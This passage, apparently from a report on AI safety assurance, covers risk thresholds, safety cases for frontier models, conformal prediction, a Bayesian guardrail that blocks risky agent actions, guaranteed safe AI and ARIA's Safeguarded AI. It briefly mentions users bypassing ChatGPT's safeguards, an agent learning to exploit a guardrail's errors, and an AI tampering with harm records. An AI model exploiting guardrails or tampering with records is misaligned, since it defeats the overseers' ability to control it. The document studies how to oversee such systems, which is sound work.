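which reaches the limit when k is 11. A model that makes attackers 11 times as likely to succeed is therefore at the threshold.

The number of attempts is an expert's guess, since most people who consider such an attack never come to anyone's attention. The table shows how the threshold changes with this number.

| Estimated attempts a year | Highest acceptable multiple of an attacker's chance |
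|---|---|
| 10 | 101 |
| 100 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2 |

The regulator accepts the same level of risk in every row. Safeguards can also raise the acceptable multiple without changing that level. If they stop 90% of the 100 attackers from using the model, the multiple rises from 11 to 101, but somebody then has to justify the 90%.

The developer still has to connect k to something it can test. A 2025 pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for cyberattacks. Experts estimated probabilities in an attack scenario using information from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for AI models. The researchers considered the method promising but in need of improvement. It makes the experts' judgement explicit, so others can dispute a particular probability. The estimates are still judgements rather than measurements,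 however, and experts who share a misconception will agree with each other.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in setting the acceptable risk first. It can bring a company's decisions closer to what society wants and direct safety spending to where it does the most good. It also makes it harder for a company that has already built a profitable model to persuade itself that the risk is acceptable. Finally, it avoids committing developers to particular safeguards too early, since they can replace one safeguard with another that reduces risk by the same amount.

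They also give reasons for caution. Estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, partly because a general-purpose model has so many uses. A company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. In the example, it could relax its capability threshold almost tenfold by arguing that 10 people a year attempt the attack instead of 100. Somebody must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty.

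Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. This seems right, because doing the calculation is useful even if the result isn't. A developer learns from it that the number of attempts matters enormously, and can then look for better evidence about that number. Developers who start from "meaningful help to a novice" may never notice that the threshold assumes something about how many novices there are. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable risk, since the public bears most of it. HSE set such limits for workers and neighbours, but no regulator has given AI developers a comparable figure.

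### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers also need an argument that connects their tests and safeguards to a claim that the model is safe enough. Since 2024, researchers have adapted the safety case for this purpose, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published sketches of possible safety cases. One is an *inability* argument, which claims that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, and is therefore well suited to a capability threshold.

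Engineers from older industries have objected that the field has adopted the name without much of the practice. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes what engineers do for a system such as an autopilot before they write the final assurance case. They describe the environment, state what the system has to achieve in it, and look for hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm. They then write safety requirements, check that these deal with every hazard, specify how the system will work, and verify that it meets the specification. If they cannot be sure of one component, they add another to compensate for it.

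Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of these topics in the company and government frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on weaker methods, such as asking people to attack the model, and on correcting the model through further training, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They call the 737 MAX an egregious example of how aircraft accidents begin with faulty requirements rather than faulty software. More testing of AI models would therefore not address the steps where errors are most likely.

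Critics also object to assessing a model by itself, because hazards lie in a system's surroundings. For this reason, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software. A language model that can describe a chemical synthesis poses a different risk in a school than in a laboratory with automated equipment. A capability threshold applies to the model wherever it is used, so whoever sets the threshold has to assume a typical or worst-case environment.

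Bloomfield and Rushby concede that developers cannot easily follow the traditional steps. The company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't know where its customers will use it, so the customers have to do much of the hazard analysis. A more serious difficulty is that nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, so engineers can't argue from its design that it will behave well. Other researchers hope to get around this difficulty with mathematical guarantees.

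*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines the safety cases that researchers have since proposed for frontier models, most of which concern the decision to release a finished model. In older industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues think the argument for safety in the proposed cases is too often that the developer found nothing wrong with the model at the end of development.

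The arguments themselves also have gaps. One published sketch goes directly from test evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. If a model fails all 50 hacking tasks in a test, its success rate on tasks of that kind is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. To conclude that the model poses no risk, the developer has to argue that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the evaluators gave the model the tools an attacker would have, that the model performed as well as it could, and that a 6% success rate would be harmless even if an attacker could try a thousand times. Each of these claims could be false, and a reviewer can challenge them only if the developer has written them down.

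Feakins and colleagues also conclude from these differences that the record of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI unless developers adopt the methods that made them work there. The researchers who introduced safety cases for AI had justified them by their long use in those industries.

The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise have partial answers. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers, deliberately concentrated on deployment and said that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Hilton and colleagues discuss steps during development, though Feakins and colleagues find the treatment thin. The field is only a few years old, while British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965. A developer may also have little choice but to rely on tests of the finished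 model. An engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade will withstand a bird strike, but a developer who removes dangerous biology papers from the training data still has to test the model to see what it learned.

A through-life safety case is still useful, though that last difficulty limits what it can achieve. If the developer records what it removed from the training data and why, a reviewer can compare a surprising test result with that record. If a model trained without those papers scores as highly as its predecessor, either the removal failed or the test measures something else. The developer could not have learned this from a test at the end alone.

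The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more sceptical. He argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people think and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. An author who has to show that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long warned against this problem, which they call "paper safety", where a document merely confirms a decision somebody has already made. They propose identifying hazards and collecting evidence about them from the start of development, when developers can still change the model in response.

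## Chosen probability bounds in AI systems with mathematical guarantees

A developer who sets a capability threshold still has to argue that a model below it is safe. Some researchers want part of that argument to be a theorem. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate or probability of harm, and the theorem guarantees, if its assumptions hold, that the AI system stays within it. Robotics researchers already do this with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Other researchers have proved a bound on the probability that an action causes harm, but have tried it only in a small simulation. The British government has funded research towards a more ambitious idea, "guaranteed safe AI".

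### Conformal prediction

Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Its designer wants a circle around the predicted position that contains the pedestrian 90% of the time, so they choose an error rate of 10%. *Conformal prediction* uses data to find the circle's radius.

The designer takes 99 recorded cases that the robot's model did not learn from, and measures how far each prediction was from the pedestrian's real position. With n of these calibration cases and an error rate of α, the radius is the distance with the rank

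⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th smallest distance is 0.8 metres, the circle has a radius of 0.8 metres.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains why this works. If a new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, then, ignoring ties, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The distance is within the cut-off in 90 of those places, so the circle has a 90% chance of containing the pedestrian. The proof doesn't assume anything about how good the model is. A poor model gets a larger circle, but the chance is still 90%.

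The designer chose the 10% and calculated the 0.8 metres from the data. The proof linking the two assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability.

The 90% is an average over all sets of 99 cases that the designer might have collected. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) distinguishes this average from the rate for the set the designer has. If the cases are independent, about 6% of sets give a circle that contains the pedestrian less than 85% of the time. The 90% is also an average over situations. If a tenth of the cases occur outside schools, the circle could contain the pedestrian only 60% of the time there and about 93% elsewhere.

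As with the failure-free bound, very low error rates require a lot of data. For an error rate of α, the method needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases, and with fewer the radius is infinite. An error rate of 10% requires 9 cases, 0.1% requires 999, and the one in a billion that aviation regulators use requires about a billion.

#### When new cases differ from the old ones

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) measured how conformal prediction performs when exchangeability fails. It applied the method to five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a target that the predicted sets contain the right answer 90% of the time. Four of the models met the target on test patients from the original dataset. On patients from a different hospital database, the sets contained the right answer only 21 to 25% of the time.

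The fifth model reached only 80% even on the original dataset. The paper attributes this to the model's poor probability estimates, but the theorem does not require good estimates. Chance or a difference between the calibration and test patients is a more likely explanation.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) suggests that a large shortfall may be a sign that exchangeability does not hold. With 99 calibration cases, bad luck could explain a later result of 85% but not one of 25%. An operator can check this only after learning the right answers, when the errors have already happened.

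A similar problem arises in robotics. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to recognise when a two-armed robot is failing. It warns that successive measurements depend on each other, and that worn parts, drifting sensors and changing surroundings alter the data, so conformal prediction's guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. Statisticians can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but they must then estimate how the calibration cases differ from the new ones.

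The chosen error rate may also apply only to false alarms, although missed failures matter more. The two-armed robot's designers set the cut-off using only normal runs, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses only successful ones, so neither guarantee limits missed failures. A monitor with a 5% rate would interrupt at most 5% of successful runs on average, but it could miss half of all failures without violating the guarantee.

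#### Robots that work beside people

Conformal prediction can replace a more cautious assumption with a measured one. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses it to predict the region that each of a person's joints might occupy, so that a robot can avoid those regions. It compares them with a model from ISO 13855, an international standard that assumes people approach machinery at fixed speeds.

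In tests on recorded human movements, the conformal regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from the standard. They missed the person's position about once in 6,250 predictions. The paper estimated that the robot would have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Regions calculated by assuming normally distributed prediction errors did not achieve this, which is good evidence for measuring the errors instead of assuming their distribution.

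The hourly figure also depends on how often people are in danger. The simulation put a person in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each operating hour. In a workshop where people spent 23 minutes an hour in its path, the robot would have about ten times as many opportunities to hit someone.

The designer also chooses how to score an error, which affects how useful the system is. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaced a fixed score with one that adapts to the situation and comes with the same guarantee. On a navigation benchmark, the robot's success rate rose from 87.8% to 91.5%, and the excess length of its routes fell from 12.2% to 4.5%.

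### Refusing actions that might cause harm

An AI system that acts on its own changes the data it will see next, so exchangeability is hard to defend. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that does not assume exchangeability. It proposes a guardrail that checks each action beforehand and blocks it if a cautious estimate of the probability of harm exceeds a chosen limit.

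The guardrail uses many *theories* of how the world works. The designer gives each theory a prior probability, and Bayesian inference updates it as data arrive. Each theory also predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' predictions could hide a minority's correct warning. Acting on the most alarming prediction would be safe, but would let any absurd theory block an action.

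Their compromise has four steps:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable, given the data.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a chosen fraction α of the total for itself and every theory above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.
4. Refuse the action if this exceeds the limit.

Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant wants to open a valve, and the designer has set a limit of 1%.

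| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm if the valve opens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 20% | 0.2% |
| C | 10% | 5% |

The average probability of harm is 0.61%, which is within the 1% limit. With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps all three theories, estimates a 5% probability of harm and keeps the valve closed. With α at 0.15, it drops theory C, estimates 0.2% and opens the valve. The decision therefore depends on α as much as on the limit.

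#### What the bound needs from the prior

The theorem also uses δ, the chance the designer accepts that the guarantee will fail. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. The designer chooses the limit, α, δ and the prior. The system estimates the updated probabilities and the harm that each theory predicts.

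The true theory must therefore be among the candidates, and the designer has to know a lower bound on its prior probability. If δ is 1% and the true theory starts with a probability of one in a million, α must be below one in 100 million. Assuming too high a prior loses the guarantee, while assuming one that is much too low keeps so many theories that the guardrail refuses almost everything. The theorem does not provide this prior, so the designer has to judge it, as an assessor does for reactor software.

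Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result that does not need α but assumes independent observations. It holds once the system has seen enough data, but they do not calculate how much, and they consider independence unrealistic. If the true theory is not among the candidates, the system will favour those that best predict its observations. These may still be wrong about harm, especially if the system has never observed any.

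Even the right data may not determine what counts as harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when somebody records it. As long as harm is recorded accurately, both theories fit the data equally well. A small enough α keeps both under consideration. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block actions that would do so.

#### The exploding slot machine

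Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An AI agent chose an arm up to 25 times and tried to collect large rewards, but the machine exploded if a reward was too large. The agent had 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, one of which was true. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000.

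Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to zero refused nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged the theories, and sometimes led to both more deaths and lower rewards.

The theorem gives no guarantee in this game once α exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The estimates were cautious much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but with a large α they were usually too low for actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The settings that worked well for the agent therefore probably had little or no mathematical guarantee, even though the designers had included the true theory in the prior.

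The experiment also shows why a limit for one action is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues included a guardrail that knew the true theory. If every action it allowed had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 actions would be

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

Keeping the total below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action. A system that took a million actions would need a limit of about one in 100 million.

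In a realistic system, a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities, because calculating them exactly would take too long. Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an open problem, along with the danger that the AI agent learns to exploit them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general framework for such guarantees. It has three components:

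- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it does not

If a company uses AI to design medicines, the specification might require that each proposed molecule have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being highly toxic. The world model would predict how each molecule affects the human body, and the verifier would use those predictions to check whether the molecule meets the limit. The proof would be only as reliable as the model's predictions about toxicity.

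Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide this kind of assurance because testers may miss failures and conditions change after release. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A mathematical bound can cover inputs that nobody has tested.

#### Where the limit and the confidence would come from

Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification in their framework to reflect "societal risk criteria", ideally determined by collective deliberation. They do not prescribe a limit of one in a million. They describe a curve that limits how often accidents of each size may happen. HSE based one point on such a curve, its criterion for accidents that kill 50 people, on the risk already tolerated at Canvey Island, but a new kind of AI system has no comparable precedent.

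Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* also mentions the option of limiting how much an AI system adds to the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. If a power grid has a 2% yearly chance of a major blackout without AI and 2.5% with it, the system adds 0.5 percentage points. It would meet a 1-percentage-point limit on the increase but not a 1% limit on the total. The public would have to decide which kind of limit it wanted as well as how high to set it.

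Confidence in the world model is a separate problem. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million per step, the guaranteed probability of completing 10,000 steps without a failure is about 99%. The remaining 1% would be far too much for a specification that allowed one failure in a million runs, even if the proof were flawless. Meeting that specification would require an ε of about 10⁻¹⁰.

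The formula does not show how to establish ε. Supporting an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence by testing would take about 30 billion independent steps without an error. Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of building world models on six levels, from having no model to proving safety in every possible world, but they give no error rates for the levels. They also suggest using Bayesian inference over many models, which again requires a prior.

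A world model can be useful without predicting everything precisely. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a range of actions. The verifier checks every action in the range, so no one has to estimate how likely each one is. But if the range is too wide, the system may be unable to do anything useful, as with an automated car that assumes the car ahead could stop instantly.

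### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal proof works on systems with complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with complete rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

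In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology. Researchers do not know what much of human DNA and RNA does, and he considers the models needed "wildly past the state of the art". For the company that designs medicines, the most important prediction would be the hardest to make. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

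Dalrymple and colleagues partly accept this point. They note that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to infer from data. But they give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model.

One reply is that the world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. The guarantee then doesn't overstate safety, but it may be too weak to be useful. If the model cannot rule out a 5% chance that a molecule is toxic, a company cannot use it to show that the risk meets a limit of one in a million.

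They also argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is less convincing because a harmful plan needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. For example, an AI system might model chemistry well enough to make one poison even if no one could predict the toxicity of every molecule.

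Finally, they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write one, because others can then look for mistakes in it. But it is a better argument for using world models to find weak assumptions than for believing that the final probability is correct.

Max Tegmark, one of the paper's co-authors, draws a stronger conclusion in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He would ban artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) unless it has quantitative safety bounds, and he compares this with the law on medicines. Drug companies, however, get their figures mainly from trials on people, so the comparison supports asking AI developers for a number but not deriving it by proof from a world model.

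### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to use powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that checked its outputs.

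The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to develop quantitative guarantees for particular uses. One team, working on the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their supply chains, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. This work is progress towards a world model, but it does not yet show that a guarantee holds in use.

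ARIA has since changed much of the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. Commercial AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon exist anyway. ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. In the updated plan of May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

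These changes postpone the hardest questions about numerical limits. A proof that a program works for every permitted input does not require anyone to choose an acceptable failure rate, and a computer is much easier to model than a human body. ARIA's reasons concern the speed of AI progress and where its money would have the most effect, so the changes do not show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible.

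Verified software also has a better record. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites flight-control software from an American military research programme, including software for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers could not break into. The obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, verifying a program the size of Sizewell B's primary protection system would take about 290 person-years.

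AI may considerably reduce the effort of producing verified code. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which ordinary AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. A failed attempt does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it. The AI model therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy, as long as the checker and the specification are correct.

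The specification can still be too weak. Ammann describes a team that used AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same requirement without compressing anything. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, whose behavior the proofs had only assumed.

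ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including ways to contain AI agents and protect code on Android devices. Ammann planned for teams to work in eight-week cycles, with independent experts attacking the software in each one. These attacks can reveal a missing requirement or a false assumption about the hardware, neither of which the proof checker can detect.

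## How assessors examine an assumed constant

Expert attackers can expose a false assumption in verified software, but most safety arguments never face such a team. An assessor has to find the weak assumptions by reading the argument and redoing its calculations. FAA guidance and research on assurance cases together suggest a review in five steps:

1. Find the constant, including any that the argument uses without stating it.
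2. Decide whether it is a target, a margin, an assumed parameter or a trigger.
3. Ask what would make it wrong.
4. Work out how much the conclusion depends on it.
5. Decide what evidence or protection would be enough.

The fourth step can save the most work, because a constant may be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

### A robot that has to stop in half a metre

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres a second and has 0.5 metres in which to stop when somebody steps in front of it. Its stopping distance is

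d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction between its tyres and the floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The manufacturer assumes a friction of 0.6, which gives a stopping distance of 0.34 metres, and concludes that the robot will stop in time.

The friction coefficient of 0.6 is an assumed parameter. Water, oil, dust or worn tyres could all reduce the real friction. At a coefficient of 0.3, the robot needs 0.68 metres to stop and hits the person.

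The manufacturer needs to show the assessor only that the friction coefficient μ stays above the *break-even value*, below which the robot no longer stops in time. Setting the stopping distance d to 0.5 metres and solving for μ gives a break-even value of 0.41. A survey with readings between 0.48 and 0.62 would therefore support the conclusion, even though it would show that the assumed value of 0.6 was wrong.

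The break-even value depends on the formula's other terms and on what the formula leaves out. This formula has no term for the time the robot takes to start braking, which amounts to assuming a delay of zero. The table shows the friction the robot needs with a delay, and at a lower speed.

| Speed | No delay | 0.05 s delay | 0.1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

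With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot fails at 2 metres a second even if the friction really is 0.6. The unstated delay therefore matters as much as the stated friction. If the delay is 0.05 seconds, slowing the robot to 1.5 metres a second would make it safe on a floor with a friction of 0.3. Slowing it may cost less than proving that the floor never gets that slippery.

If the manufacturer keeps the higher speed, the assessor has to decide how much evidence is enough. With no delay, 59 readings at random places, all above 0.41, would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the floor is above 0.41. Making the same claim about 99.9% of the floor would take about 3,000 readings. Either claim would describe only the conditions on the day of the survey, so readings from a dry floor in August would be weak evidence about the loading bay in January.

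If the disputed number were a target, such as one failed stop in 10,000, the assessor would instead ask who had the authority to set it and whether the manufacturer had applied it correctly.

### What the FAA accepts as justification

Paragraph 7.9 of the FAA's guidance on system safety covers the last two steps. Manufacturers should identify and justify the assumptions, data and methods behind an analysis, and include the justification in the analysis. They can validate an assumption from experience with identical or similar systems, allowing for differences in design, environment and how heavily the equipment is used.

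An earlier model of the robot with the same tyres may have run for years in a dry furniture depot. That experience supports the assumption in another dry depot, but hardly at all in a wet fish market. For some failures, the FAA lets manufacturers rely on the service history of similar equipment, but expects them to list the differences and explain why the history still applies. The list helps assessors because they can dispute a particular difference more easily than a general claim of similarity.

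If experience cannot validate a critical assumption, the manufacturer can either add conservatism or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty, as with the pilots' response time. The break-even calculation is a simple way to show this, but somebody still has to argue that friction will not fall below 0.41. Adding conservatism also requires some idea of how wrong the value could be. Assuming a friction of 0.5 instead of 0.6 is more cautious, but would not protect anyone on a floor with a friction of 0.3.

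When a manufacturer has added conservatism to a new kind of system, the FAA lets the manufacturer collect data in service and then relax the resulting precautions, for example by checking a component less often. Paragraph 7.9 does not call for data that could show an assumption to be too optimistic, so an assessor who wants such data has to look elsewhere in the safety case.

The FAA limits when a safety analysis can multiply a risk by the probability of a bad condition. If an aircraft is designed to fly in cloud, the analysis should usually treat cloud as certain. For some other conditions, the FAA lists accepted probabilities, and a manufacturer that wants to use a different one needs valid statistics or service experience. By the same reasoning, the maker of a robot designed for wet loading bays should assume a wet floor. Multiplying by the share of rainy days would average the danger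 over dry days, when it is absent.

### Confidence arguments

Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which claims branch down to their supporting evidence. The notation has separate symbols for assumptions, which the argument takes as true without further support, and for justifications, which give the reason for a choice. For example, "Friction is at least 0.41 wherever the robot drives" would be an assumption, and the reason for accepting one failed stop in 10,000 would be a justification.

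A reviewer can list the declared constants from such a diagram, but can't tell from it whether an engineer measured the friction or copied it from a textbook. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues address this by adding a second argument. The *safety argument* contains only claims about hazards and how the design controls them, and the *confidence argument* gives the reasons to believe it. Labels on the diagram link the two at each inference, each assumption or other piece of context, and each item of evidence in the safety argument.

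The confidence argument for an assumption has to show that the assumption has good grounds, that the people making it have identified the gaps in their knowledge, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable. A gap can be acceptable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument is not sensitive to it, which is close to the FAA's test.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with an insulin pump. The safety argument relies on the pump's design document, but patients might alter their pumps so that they no longer match it. The confidence argument is that patients are generally responsible, nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's internal checks would probably detect an alteration. The internal checks are the strongest reason, because a patient who has altered a pump may not report it.

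If a gap is not acceptable, developers have four options. For the robot, they could:

- change the design, for example by fitting tyres with more grip
- restrict its operation, for example by keeping it out of the loading bay
- add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, such as braking trials
- strengthen the evidence they already have by measuring more of the floor

Developers could always gather more evidence, so Hawkins and colleagues want the effort to reflect the risk a gap creates. They also suggest checking whether separate lines of argument share a weakness. If the engineers ran the braking trials and the friction survey on the same dry morning, both results could be wrong for wet floors.

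### Searching for defeaters

Confidence arguments start from reasons to believe a claim, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, put more weight on reasons to doubt it. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. An *undercutting* defeater is an objection to the claim's support, for example that the friction survey took place in summer. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a friction reading of 0.35 beside a freezer door.

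Engineers must answer each defeater, or objection to the argument, by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. They record the defeaters they have answered, much as they log hazards. They stop looking for new ones when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of reasoning to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are. This helps to find hidden constants. Suppose the argument is that the robot will stop in time because friction is at least 0.41, braking starts at once, and the robot detects people at 0.5 metres. A reviewer can object that all three claims could be true on a ramp. Going down a 5% slope with a friction of 0.41, the robot needs about 0.57 metres to stop. The argument assumed a slope of zero, and it becomes deductive only when the engineers add and support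 a claim that the floor is level. During development, they can fill such a gap with a placeholder claim that something is missing.

#### How strongly evidence supports a claim

Evidence can be consistent with a claim and still say little about it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure they discuss, which comes from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

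[P(e|c) − P(e|not c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|not c)]

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that friction stays above 0.41 all year, and the robot passes a series of braking trials. The probabilities in the table are invented.

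| Trials | Chance of passing if the claim is true | If it is false | Measure | Belief in the claim, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a dry floor | 99% | 95% | 0.02 | 81% |
| On the wettest part of the floor | 95% | 10% | 0.81 | 97% |

An engineer who says she is 81% confident after the dry trials may be right, but she had almost all of that confidence before them. Assessors of reactor software have to separate their prior beliefs from their test results for the same reason. More trials on a dry floor would add little, because everyone would expect the robot to pass again.

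Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers have checked a test oracle against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. They assign this evidence a weight of zero. This is somewhat harsh, since the check could have exposed an oracle that was wrong about the unchanged requirements, but it does identify the missing evidence. They usually advise against precise numbers and prefer to rate the probabilities as low, medium or high.

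Some doubts will remain after any search. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system that can tolerate two faults. Its designers may have good evidence that this is enough, but three faults could still occur. They should estimate how likely that is and how bad it would be, decide whether to accept the risk, and record the decision.

### Monitoring an assumption in service

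An assumption that is true when the assessor approves a system can become false later. The warehouse may change its cleaning fluid, or its owner may buy cheaper tyres. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, addresses this with *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case, so that crossing the threshold casts doubt on that claim.

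The operator could track the friction in the robot's emergency stops and investigate if more than 1 in 1,000 showed a value below 0.5, which leaves some room above the break-even value of 0.41. Counting collisions instead would reveal the problem only after somebody had been hit. Somebody has to choose both the rate and the friction threshold that trigger an investigation. Even if the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, there would be a 5% chance of five or more low readings in 2,000 stops. A stricter trigger would give earlier warning but more false alarms.

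The monitor must also be able to detect when friction is too low. A gentle stop, at 1 metre per second squared, shows only that the coefficient of friction is at least 0.10, so months of such stops would provide almost no evidence about whether it is above 0.41. The operator would need regular test stops at full braking, or sensors that detect slipping wheels.

Engineers need to plan such monitoring before the system enters service. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes linking claims about the design to a separate argument about operation. For example, a component's claimed failure rate may depend on how often mechanics maintain it. The operator then has to show that the maintenance is happening and, if it isn't, knows which part of the safety case fails.

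### Whether safety cases encourage people to believe them

Nancy Leveson, an American safety researcher, is the best-known critic of safety cases. According to Hawkins, one of her main objections is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore the rest. She also objects that engineers write safety cases after finishing the design, when it is too late to change much, and that a safety case can become mere paperwork.

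All three problems have occurred in practice. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. He concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care. His finding supports the use of safety cases, provided people prepare them well.

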